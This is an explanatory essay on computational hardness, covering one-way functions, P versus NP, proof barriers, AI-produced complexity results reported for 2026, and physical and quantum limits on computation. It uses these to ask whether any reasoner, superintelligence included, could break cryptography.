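# Computational hardness limits on any reasoner, and what they imply for superintelligence

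## One-way functions and what it means for a problem to be hard

A computational hardness limit is a lower bound on the work needed to solve a problem, whether a person or a machine is solving it. Computational complexity theory studies these limits, and cryptography depends on them. A bank's website, for example, is secure only as long as recovering its secret key would take more computation than an eavesdropper can perform. The limits also come up in the debate about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because a problem that is hard for every possible method would be hard for that system too. For most of the problems that matter here, nobody has proved that the limit exists. Cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that a particular problem has no efficient algorithm (an algorithm is any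 procedure exact enough for a machine to follow).

The standard example is multiplication. A person can multiply the primes 10,007 and 10,009 on paper in a minute or two and get 100,160,063. Someone given only the product would need much longer to recover the primes. The obvious method, trial division, is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder, which here first happens at the 1,230th prime. A computer can do this almost instantly. But the keys of RSA, the best-known public-key encryption system, are commonly products of two 1,024-bit primes, which are 2,048-bit numbers with about 617 decimal digits. Multiplying the two primes by the schoolbook method takes roughly a million single-bit steps. Trial division has to work through the primes below 2¹⁰²⁴, of which there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰⁵. A machine that had performed 10¹⁸ divisions a second since the Big Bang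 would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

Trial division is a poor method, however. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. If a number of that size is the product of two equally long primes, trial division would need more than 10¹³² divisions to factor it. So the failure of one method is very weak evidence that a problem is hard, and a useful definition of hardness has to cover all methods.

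### Polynomial time, P, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length of its input, n, counted in bits or digits. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes about n² steps, while trial division on an n-bit number takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Doubling n quadruples the first count and squares the second. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n bounds its running time, which is the usual formal meaning of "efficient".

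P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is whether a road map contains a route between two towns that is shorter than 50 kilometers. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, to prove that 100,160,063 has a divisor between 2 and 10,008, it is enough to give the number 10,007, which a single division confirms. Every problem in P is also in NP. The conjecture that some NP problems are not in P, written P ≠ NP, remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that it is often regarded as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. AI systems have recently proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23, 2026, and theorists had treated the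 conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

To compare the difficulty of two problems, theorists look for a reduction, a method that turns any solver for one problem into a solver for another. The first problem is then at least as hard as the second. RSA is an example, which Zhang (2026) sets out in general form in *What AI Cannot Solve*. The public key is the product N = p × q together with an exponent e. The private key is a second exponent d that undoes e. Anyone who knows p and q can compute (p − 1)(q − 1) and then find d, the number for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With the small primes above and e = 5, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 100,140,048 and d is 60,084,029. A few added lines of arithmetic therefore turn any factoring program into a program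 for breaking RSA. Nobody has shown the converse, and there may be a way to break RSA without factoring.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Factoring a number N reduces directly to satisfiability. One writes the circuit that multiplies two unknown numbers as a formula and fixes its output to the bits of N, and any setting that satisfies the formula gives two factors of N. So a fast program for satisfiability would break RSA. Nobody has found a reduction from satisfiability to factoring, and most theorists doubt that factoring is NP-hard.

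### The definition of a one-way function

A one-way function is a function that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse on more than a negligible share of random inputs. The formal version, given in its standard cryptographic form in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019), starts from a function f that maps bit strings to bit strings and that some algorithm computes in polynomial time. Such an f is one-way if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A, there is a negligible function μ such that for every n

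Pr [ A(1ⁿ, f(x)) is a preimage of f(x) ] ≤ μ(n),

where x is a uniformly random string of n bits.

A is the attacker. "Probabilistic" means that A may toss coins, and the probability is over both those coins and the choice of x. A preimage of f(x) is any string that f sends to the same value, so A need not recover x itself. If it had to, a function that sends every input to 0 would count as one-way, since nobody could tell which input produced the 0. Yet that function is trivial to reverse, because every string is a preimage of 0. The first argument, 1ⁿ, is a string of n ones. It allows A time polynomial in n even when f(x) is far shorter than x. Without it, a function that returned only the length of x would look hard to reverse merely because A had no time to write out n bits.

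"Negligible" also has an exact meaning. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. This threshold fits the definition of "efficient" as polynomial time. An attacker who breaks one key in n¹⁰⁰ can expect to break one after trying n¹⁰⁰ keys, which is still a polynomial number. If the chance of success on each try is negligible, the chance of succeeding at least once in polynomially many tries is also negligible.

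Multiplication as it stands does not clearly meet this definition. If x encodes two random 1,024-bit integers, both are prime only about once in half a million draws, and many of the other products are easier to split. What multiplication offers is a candidate for a weak one-way function, which Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define as one that no efficient algorithm reverses with probability better than 1 − 1/q(n), for some polynomial q. That turns out to be enough. A theorem that Andrew Yao published in 1982 converts any weak one-way function into a strong one: apply f to many independent inputs and demand that the attacker reverse all of them. If the attacker handled m copies separately and failed on each with probability 1/q, the chance of complete success would be (1 − 1/q)^m, or about e^(−m/q), which is already negligible at m = n × q. A real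 attacker need not handle the copies separately, and ruling out any benefit from that is the difficult part of the proof. (RSA avoids the issue by choosing primes to begin with.)

Besides factoring, Liu and Pass name as candidates the discrete logarithm, which means recovering the exponent a from the remainder of gᵃ on division by a known prime, and certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that any of these is one-way, or that one-way functions exist at all. Yet encryption and digital signatures are impossible without them, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) point out in their survey, *Average-Case Complexity*. A one-way function lets anyone set a hard puzzle while knowing the answer, by choosing x at random, publishing f(x) and keeping x secret. Russell Impagliazzo observed that an efficient way of generating hard problems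 together with their solutions exists if and only if a one-way function does.

### Hard on some inputs, hard on most

Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem may not be a secure basis for cryptography, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. P ≠ NP implies that every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but it doesn't establish how rare those inputs are or whether anybody could find one. Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, imagines a problem whose easy instances take quadratic time to solve and whose hard instances take exponential time both to solve and to find. Such a problem would be intractable in the worst case, but the universe would be too small ever to produce a hard instance.

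Liu and Pass discuss a less fanciful case, 3SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause of the formula is an OR of three variables or their negations. 3SAT is NP-hard. If a formula with n variables and 1,000n clauses is drawn at random, a given setting of the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of settings that satisfy the whole formula is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(1000n), which is less than 2^(−191n). Practically every such formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and a program that prints "no" without reading the input is almost always right. But it is an open question whether any efficient program can handle these formulas without ever being wrong, if it may decline to answer only on rare occasions. The difficulty depends on what counts as a failure, even when the problem and the distribution are fixed.

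Expected running time is a poor basis for defining "hard on average", because a quadratic slowdown can turn an efficient algorithm into an exponential one. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey gives the example of an algorithm that takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. The exceptional input comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds only one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the same input takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average. Levin avoided this problem by limiting how often long runs can occur. Under his definition, an algorithm is efficient on average if the probability that it runs for more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ, for some constant c > 0. This allows slow inputs as long as they become rarer the slower they are.

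Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist, so cryptography might be impossible even if P ≠ NP. The natural way to prove the implication would be a reduction that uses an algorithm for reversing f on random inputs to solve 3SAT on every input. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that, under standard assumptions, no such proof can work if the reduction fixes all its queries to the inverting algorithm in advance. Reductions that choose each query based on earlier answers, or that inspect the inverting algorithm's code, have not been ruled out. Liu and Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain natural problem is hard on average. The problem is to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a fixed polynomial number of steps. Hard on average here means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets this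 length wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large enough n.

### Large n and a fixed key length

The definition is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't establish whether a key of a particular size is secure. Suppose someone found an algorithm that factors n-bit numbers in n¹⁰ steps. Factoring would then take polynomial time and would no longer provide a candidate one-way function. But at n = 2,048 the algorithm would need 2¹¹⁰ steps, about 10³³, so existing keys would remain secure. If the algorithm instead took 2^(n/100) steps, its running time would be exponential and factoring would still provide a candidate one-way function, but a 2,048-bit key could be broken in about 1.5 million steps.

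Concrete security avoids this by putting numbers in the definition. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) defines a function as (T, ε)-one-way if every randomized circuit of size at most T reverses it with probability at most ε. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates for inputs of one length. The circuit version of the asymptotic definition requires this condition to hold with T = nᶜ and ε = 1/nᶜ for every constant c, once n is large enough.

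Engineers use a cruder measure, in which a scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2ᵏ operations. At 128 bits, that attack would take a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second about eleven trillion years. Bits of security account only for the attacks people have thought of so far, whereas the (T, ε) definition covers every circuit of the given size.

### Why the definition covers every reasoner

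The definition requires f to be hard to invert "for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm", and this phrase matters for superintelligence because, as Zhang remarks, such security definitions already cover efficient AI-based adversaries. A running language model is a probabilistic algorithm that performs a long series of multiplications and additions with some random choices. A system that writes its own code, trains its successors and runs ten thousand copies of itself is a larger one. The definition limits A's running time and gives it only f(x), but it doesn't restrict how A was made or how ingenious it is. In the circuit version, A can even have any amount of prior learning built in, as long as it fits within the size bound, because the circuit may depend on the input length in any way. The definition doesn't protect against someone who gets x without inverting f, for example by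 copying it from a stolen laptop.

Extending a limit on every algorithm to every reasoner requires an assumption about the physical world. In one common formulation, the Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer Alan Turing described in the 1930s, can carry out every effective computation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*, 1997). Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011) distinguishes this mathematical thesis, which the original arguments support, from a physical thesis about what physical systems can compute. Claims about brains or AI hardware require the physical thesis.

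It also needs a claim about speed. Computability theory deals with what machines can compute in principle, and complexity theory with practical limits, a contrast that Cuffaro draws in *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity*. The efficient version of the thesis supplies the claim about speed. In Levin's version, a Turing machine can simulate any computation of t steps on an s-bit device in t steps times a polynomial in s. If that holds for a brain, or for whatever a superintelligence runs on, then a polynomial-time algorithm could simulate any physical mind that reversed f in polynomial time, and so reverse f itself. A one-way function has no such algorithm, so no such mind could exist. A mind could escape this conclusion only by using a physical process that ordinary computers cannot simulate without an enormous slowdown.

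Levin recounts that Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, proved that factoring takes only a polynomial number of arithmetic operations if each operation counts as one step, however long the numbers are. Squaring a number doubles its length, so repeated squaring soon produces numbers of cosmological size, and one operation on such a number can test exponentially many candidate factors. Cryptographers concluded that counting such an operation as one step was physically unrealistic, so they kept using RSA.

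Quantum computers are the known challenge to the efficient thesis that is hardest to dismiss. Shor's algorithm factors integers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and no one knows how to simulate it efficiently on a conventional one. Levin doubted in 2003 that such a machine was possible. He argued that the algorithm depends on quantum amplitudes accurate to hundreds of decimal places, and that no physical law had ever been confirmed beyond about a dozen. No quantum computer large enough to threaten RSA existed in late 2026, so experiment has not settled the question, but governments plan on the assumption that Levin is wrong. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Either way, the definition is easy to extend to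 minds on quantum hardware by letting A range over polynomial-time quantum algorithms. Factoring and the discrete logarithm then drop off the list of candidates, while the lattice problems so far stay on it.

### Least possible cost and best known cost

The minimum computation a problem requires is the amount the best possible algorithm would use, whether or not anyone has found that algorithm. The best known algorithm may use more. A more intelligent mathematician or machine may find a faster algorithm and narrow the gap, but cannot lower the minimum, because the minimum already takes into account every possible algorithm, including any they might find.

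A program can be short and fast even though no one knows how to find it. Hash functions, which compress a file of any length to a short fingerprint, are an example. SHA-512, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 512 bits. It is secure only if nobody can produce a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, since there are more files than fingerprints, but the best known general method of finding one is to hash about 2²⁵⁶ random files and wait for two to match. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that for any such function there is a short, fast program that outputs a collision, because a colliding pair can be written into the program itself. No one can write this program for SHA-512, because no one knows such a pair. Calling SHA-512 collision resistant therefore means that "no human being knows the algorithm",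 in the words of the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*. Rogaway restated the field's theorems in terms of knowledge. If someone knows how to break a protocol built on the hash function, an explicit procedure converts that knowledge into a collision.

The same trick works against any single RSA key, since a two-line program that prints its factors exists. It does not work against a one-way function, because x is random, n can be arbitrarily large, and no program of reasonable size can contain the answers to all the instances. The least computation needed to solve a problem of this type is a meaningful quantity and could be enormous, but nobody knows what it is. As benwr (2026) writes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, there are basically no problems that anyone has proved to be hard in the way cryptography requires. In principle, someone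 could find a fast algorithm tomorrow. People believe factoring is hard because capable people have tried for decades to find a fast algorithm for it and failed. That evidence is stronger the harder and more varied the attempts have been, but until very recently they all came from minds of roughly one kind.

Zhang argues that AI affects how quickly new attacks are found. Matishak and Martin report that by December 2, 2026, AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use, although the US agencies that announced this saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The amount of computation needed for the best known attacks is therefore falling, and no proof rules out that factoring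 could take almost as little computation as multiplication.

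## Limits proved for every algorithm, and limits set by physics

Nobody has proved that factoring takes much more computation than multiplication, but some other limits on computation have been proved. The oldest dates from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

Suppose an infallible predictor H existed. Given the text of any program and an input, H would always output either "stops" or "runs forever" after a finite time. A programmer could then write a short program C that takes a program text x, uses H to predict what x does when given its own text, and does the opposite. When C is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Theorists call this a diagonal argument. In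 a table with programs down the side and their texts along the top, C behaves differently from every program at the diagonal entry, where that program receives its own text.

As Zhang notes, more computing power does not remove the contradiction. The same limit appears in other subjects. For every program there is a polynomial equation that has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions. No algorithm can find, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, a reasoner that works from a fixed, consistent list of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

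All these results are about solving every case, and a reasoner may still solve any particular case it meets. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that a program searching for a counterexample will never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. Zhang likewise points out that the lack of a general solver does not make the particular instances in a cryptosystem secure.

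The halting problem can be solved in principle for a machine with finite memory. A machine with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. With 1,000 bits of memory, however, that could mean watching for about 10³⁰¹ steps, so for real machines the question is how long a prediction takes.

### Problems that provably take exponential time

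The diagonal argument also works with a time limit. Given a program x whose text is n bits long, the problem is to decide whether x answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. Running x for 2ⁿ steps settles this. If a faster predictor F always gave the right answer in n¹⁰⁰ steps, a program C could run F on its input and answer the opposite. Padding C's text with comments to a little over 1,000 bits makes n¹⁰⁰ smaller than 2ⁿ, so C finishes within the limit and F is wrong about C. The same argument rules out a predictor that runs in any other polynomial time.

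This is a case of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In general, if one time limit exceeds another by slightly more than a logarithmic factor, some problem can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps, but no algorithm can solve them in n².

Predicting programs is an artificial problem, but reductions show that some more natural problems are at least as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an n by n chessboard takes exponential time. They showed that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to this one, so a polynomial-time chess solver would give a polynomial-time F, which cannot exist. Their rules allow games of exponential length, and the proof fails if a version of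 the fifty-move rule keeps games short. The proof also does not apply to the ordinary 8 by 8 board, which has a fixed number of positions. Chess programs beat every human on that board without having solved the game.

The proof covers only deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, so it does not by itself support a claim about all reasoners. If F made random choices, C would make them too, and the original question was only about programs that don't. Theorists expect randomness to save little time, but this proof does not show that.

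The theorem is also of little use for building a cipher, because it guarantees hardness only in the worst case and gives the person who sets a problem no shortcut to the answer.

### A cipher that no amount of thought can break

One cipher, the one-time pad, is secure without any assumption about hardness. Two people share a random key as long as the message. The sender adds the key to the message letter by letter, counting A as 0 and wrapping around from Z to A, and the receiver subtracts it.

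Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts XQK. The message was YES if the key was ZMS, or NAY if the key was KQM. Exactly one key produces XQK for each three-letter message, and all keys were equally likely, so the eavesdropper's odds on each message are the same as before the interception. Trying all 17,576 keys produces all 17,576 three-letter strings, with no reason to prefer one. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length. A superintelligence could use what it knows about the sender to guess the message, but the intercepted text would add only the message's length.

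The protection depends on the key being truly random, kept secret, and used only once. If a sender uses one key for two messages, subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between the messages, which is often enough to recover both. American codebreakers read some Soviet cables from the 1940s because Soviet pad makers had issued duplicate pages.

Shannon also proved that no shorter key can give perfect secrecy. With a 128-bit key and a 1,000-bit message, an attacker who could try every key would be left with at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, and usually only one of those would make sense. Encryption with short keys therefore works only if finding the right key takes too much computation, which is assumed but not proved.

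### Why P ≠ NP has resisted proof

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so it must be at least as hard to find as a proof of P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an attacker could invert any efficiently computable function f in polynomial time. Given y = f(x) for an n-bit x, the attacker could ask whether y has an n-bit preimage that starts with 0. This question is in NP because such a preimage is a short proof of "yes", so the attacker could answer it in polynomial time. The answer fixes the first bit, a second question fixes the next, and after n questions the attacker has a complete preimage.

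In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that diagonal arguments alone cannot settle whether P = NP. They considered programs with access to an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers one fixed type of question in a single step. The diagonal arguments above still work if every program can consult the same oracle, because a program that simulates another can pass the other's questions to the oracle. They constructed one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP. A proof that worked with any oracle would contradict one of these two results, so it cannot settle the question. This obstacle is called the relativization barrier.

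The first oracle solves any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and with access to it, P and NP become the same class. The second hides at most one secret string of each length n and confirms a correct guess. Anyone who knows the string can prove that it exists with a single question, while a program without it has to search up to 2ⁿ candidates.

Theorists turned to circuits, whose individual gates they could analyze. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that most of the resulting proofs relied on the same kind of property: functions with small circuits lack it, a reasonable share of random functions have it, and an efficient test can detect it from a complete table of a function's values. They called such proofs natural. They then assumed that strong one-way functions exist, meaning ones that take at least 2 to the power nᶜ steps to reverse,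 for some constant c > 0. Cryptographers can use these to build functions that have small circuits but that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A natural proof that some NP problem needs large circuits would provide such a test, so under this assumption no such proof exists.

This natural-proofs barrier depends on the existence of strong one-way functions, which cryptographers would like to prove. If such functions exist, the most familiar methods cannot prove that NP problems need large circuits. Otherwise the barrier disappears, along with the strongest form of cryptographic security. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists a third barrier, algebrization, which dates from 2008 and extends relativization to certain algebraic techniques. It also reports that in June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised anyone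 attempting P ≠ NP to try first to prove that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quadratic time, and added that this would fail too.

### What AI systems proved in November 2026

The largest recent advance was in algebra. The determinant and the permanent are both computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n by n matrix, both combine n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different suitable job.

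The signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Gaussian elimination, the standard row-by-row method for solving linear equations, finds the determinant of a 30 by 30 matrix with about 9,000 multiplications, although the formula has 2.7 × 10³² terms. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists for algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials by addition and multiplication and can reuse intermediate results. His conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that such circuits compute with polynomially many operations. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP.

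On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that give different lower bounds on the size of a circuit for the permanent. Anthropic's bound is 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's, according to Aaronson, is exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where Ω hides a constant factor. Both grow faster than any polynomial. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that nobody had proved a lower bound above about n² log n in more than forty years. It also reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with 73,000 lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean.

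The new bounds are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method needs. For a matrix with n = 2²⁷ rows, about 134 million, Anthropic's bound would be n³, or 2⁸¹, if its hidden constant were 1. The best known method would need about 2 to the power 134 million operations. The proof shows that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuit, but computing it could still take far fewer operations than the best known method uses.

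Fortnow outlines the method in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's proof splits into two cases, using an argument about matrix rank for one and diagonalization for the other. Aaronson expects the diagonal step to explain how both proofs get around the natural-proofs barrier. A diagonal argument constructs a function that disagrees with every small circuit, so it doesn't need a property that random functions share.

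P versus NP is harder because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. They can also examine individual bits and branch on what they find, so algebraic circuits may be much weaker. Fortnow illustrates the difference with two problems that look alike. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), but deciding whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero only takes trying random numbers. This works because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) cites Varun Kanade of Oxford University, who also thinks that P versus NP will need new mathematical methods.

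On November 24, 2026, OpenAI settled the value of the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. This is the smallest number for which about n^ω arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two n by n matrices, though strictly the exponent may have to be larger than ω by an arbitrarily small amount. The schoolbook method gives ω ≤ 3, and ω is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, this gives ω < 2.81. Decades of refinements lowered the bound to 2.37286 in a paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, and slightly further after that. In October 2026 OpenAI reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25 (Fortnow, *Open No More*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The 111-page November paper, described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,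 and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), supplies the matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4.

This limit applies to a task that computers perform constantly, but it is mild. At n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, n^(9/4) is a billion, only ten times the number of entries in the answer.

The result also shows how unreliable expert opinion can be about the minimum number of operations a problem requires. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2, which turned out to be too low. The same post reports another OpenAI paper from November 24, about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method needs about N log N operations for N samples and had been the best known since the 1960s. OpenAI proved that the least possible number of linear gates is about N times the square root of log N,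 so the standard method had used more operations than necessary for decades.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, nobody has published a proof that P = NP, that P ≠ NP, or that one-way functions exist. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) report rumors of results that AI companies consider too dangerous to release. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) calls some of the rumors about encryption irresponsible and writes that no one knows whether P = NP, although the big AI companies are spending millions to find out.

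Specialists disagree about how close a proof is. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. A reader objects in a comment that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The reader compares the problem with the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which must once have looked just as hopeless because it concerns all possible arrangements, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

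Aaronson now feels that a proof that P ≠ NP is not far off. The main reason is the matrix result. Aaronson had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and OpenAI found such a bound seven weeks after its own upper bound. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of what AI cannot prove, but it is weaker evidence about P versus NP, because the bound, like the one for the permanent, concerns arithmetic operations. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP is true has hardly changed. It fell from 97% to 95% in October, when AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture about 3SAT, and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

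### What physics charges for a computation

Physics also limits computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of physics never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between them must pass into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

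Suppose an attacker tries every possible 128-bit key and erases one bit per key. At Landauer's minimum, the 2¹²⁸ erasures would use about 10¹⁸ joules. Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this is roughly fourteen hours of world consumption, which a determined civilization could supply. A more realistic attack would use far more energy, because testing one key takes thousands of logical operations, and present-day chips release thousands of times Landauer's minimum for each.

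For a 256-bit key, the energy required is about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. Converting the whole mass of the Sun to energy would yield 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, so the attacker would need nearly two billion Suns. At the temperature of deep space, just under 3 kelvin, the attacker would need about 17 million Suns.

But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid nearly all erasure. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to undo that step. To test a key, it would run the cipher forward, note whether the key fits, and run the cipher backward to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle it could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys using almost no energy, so the figure of two billion Suns is a limit only for machines that erase information. In practice a reversible computer would have to run slowly to release little heat, and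 correcting its errors would still require erasing bits.

Limits on speed apply to reversible computers too. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann used quantum mechanics to estimate that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd derived a bound from a theorem on how fast a quantum system with a given energy can move from one state to a distinguishable one. Under this bound, a kilogram can perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass-energy is available for computing. The computer must contain this energy but does not use it up.

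These limits are very high. At Lloyd's rate and one operation per key, a one-kilogram computer could try 2¹²⁸ keys in less than a trillionth of a second. It would need 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try 2²⁵⁶ keys, but a computer with the mass of the Earth would need only about 36 seconds. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, whose matter would be hotter than the core of a star. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is roughly 2³⁹⁹. Trying every 512-bit key would take 10³⁴ times as many. Since using a longer key takes little extra work, anyone can choose a key that is safe from exhaustive search by any machine these laws allow.

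### Quantum search

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that picks out one marked item among N, such as the correct key, with about (π/4)√N queries. Each query checks whether an item is the marked one. An ordinary computer, which has to try items one at a time, needs about N/2 queries on average.

The algorithm begins with all N items in superposition, which means each has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of seeing that item on measurement. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each round uses one query to reverse the sign of the marked item's amplitude, then replaces each amplitude with twice the average amplitude minus its current value. With four items, the amplitudes start at ½. After the query, the marked one is −½ and the average is ¼. The second step changes the marked amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so a single query finds the marked item with certainty.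 With more items, each early round adds about 2/√N to the marked amplitude, and bringing it close to 1 takes about √N rounds.

For a 128-bit key this means about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, which would take around 460 years at a billion rounds a second. A 256-bit key would take nearly 10²² years at the same rate. Extra machines help less than in an ordinary search. A million quantum computers that each search a millionth of the keys finish only a thousand times faster than one.

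No quantum algorithm can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved it with a short argument. When an algorithm makes T queries on a list with no marked item, each query is spread over the N items, with weights that add up to 1. If one item, y, is then marked, a query that gave y the weight w changes the computer's state by at most 2√w, compared with the run without the mark. The average of the square roots of the N weights is at most 1/√N, so, averaged over the possible choices of y, all T queries together change the final state by at most 2T/√N. To notice the mark reliably, the algorithm has to end in a clearly different state, so T must be at least a fixed fraction of √N.

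Another recent proof limits what quantum computers can gain when the data have no pattern. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. On most huge tables of random bits, quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions with fewer queries than ordinary computers, but by no more than a polynomial factor. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that the result is narrow. Exponential speedups are possible even with random data when the task is to find an object rather than answer yes or no, as Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022. Shor's factoring algorithm is also unaffected, because it works on a function that repeats at regular intervals.

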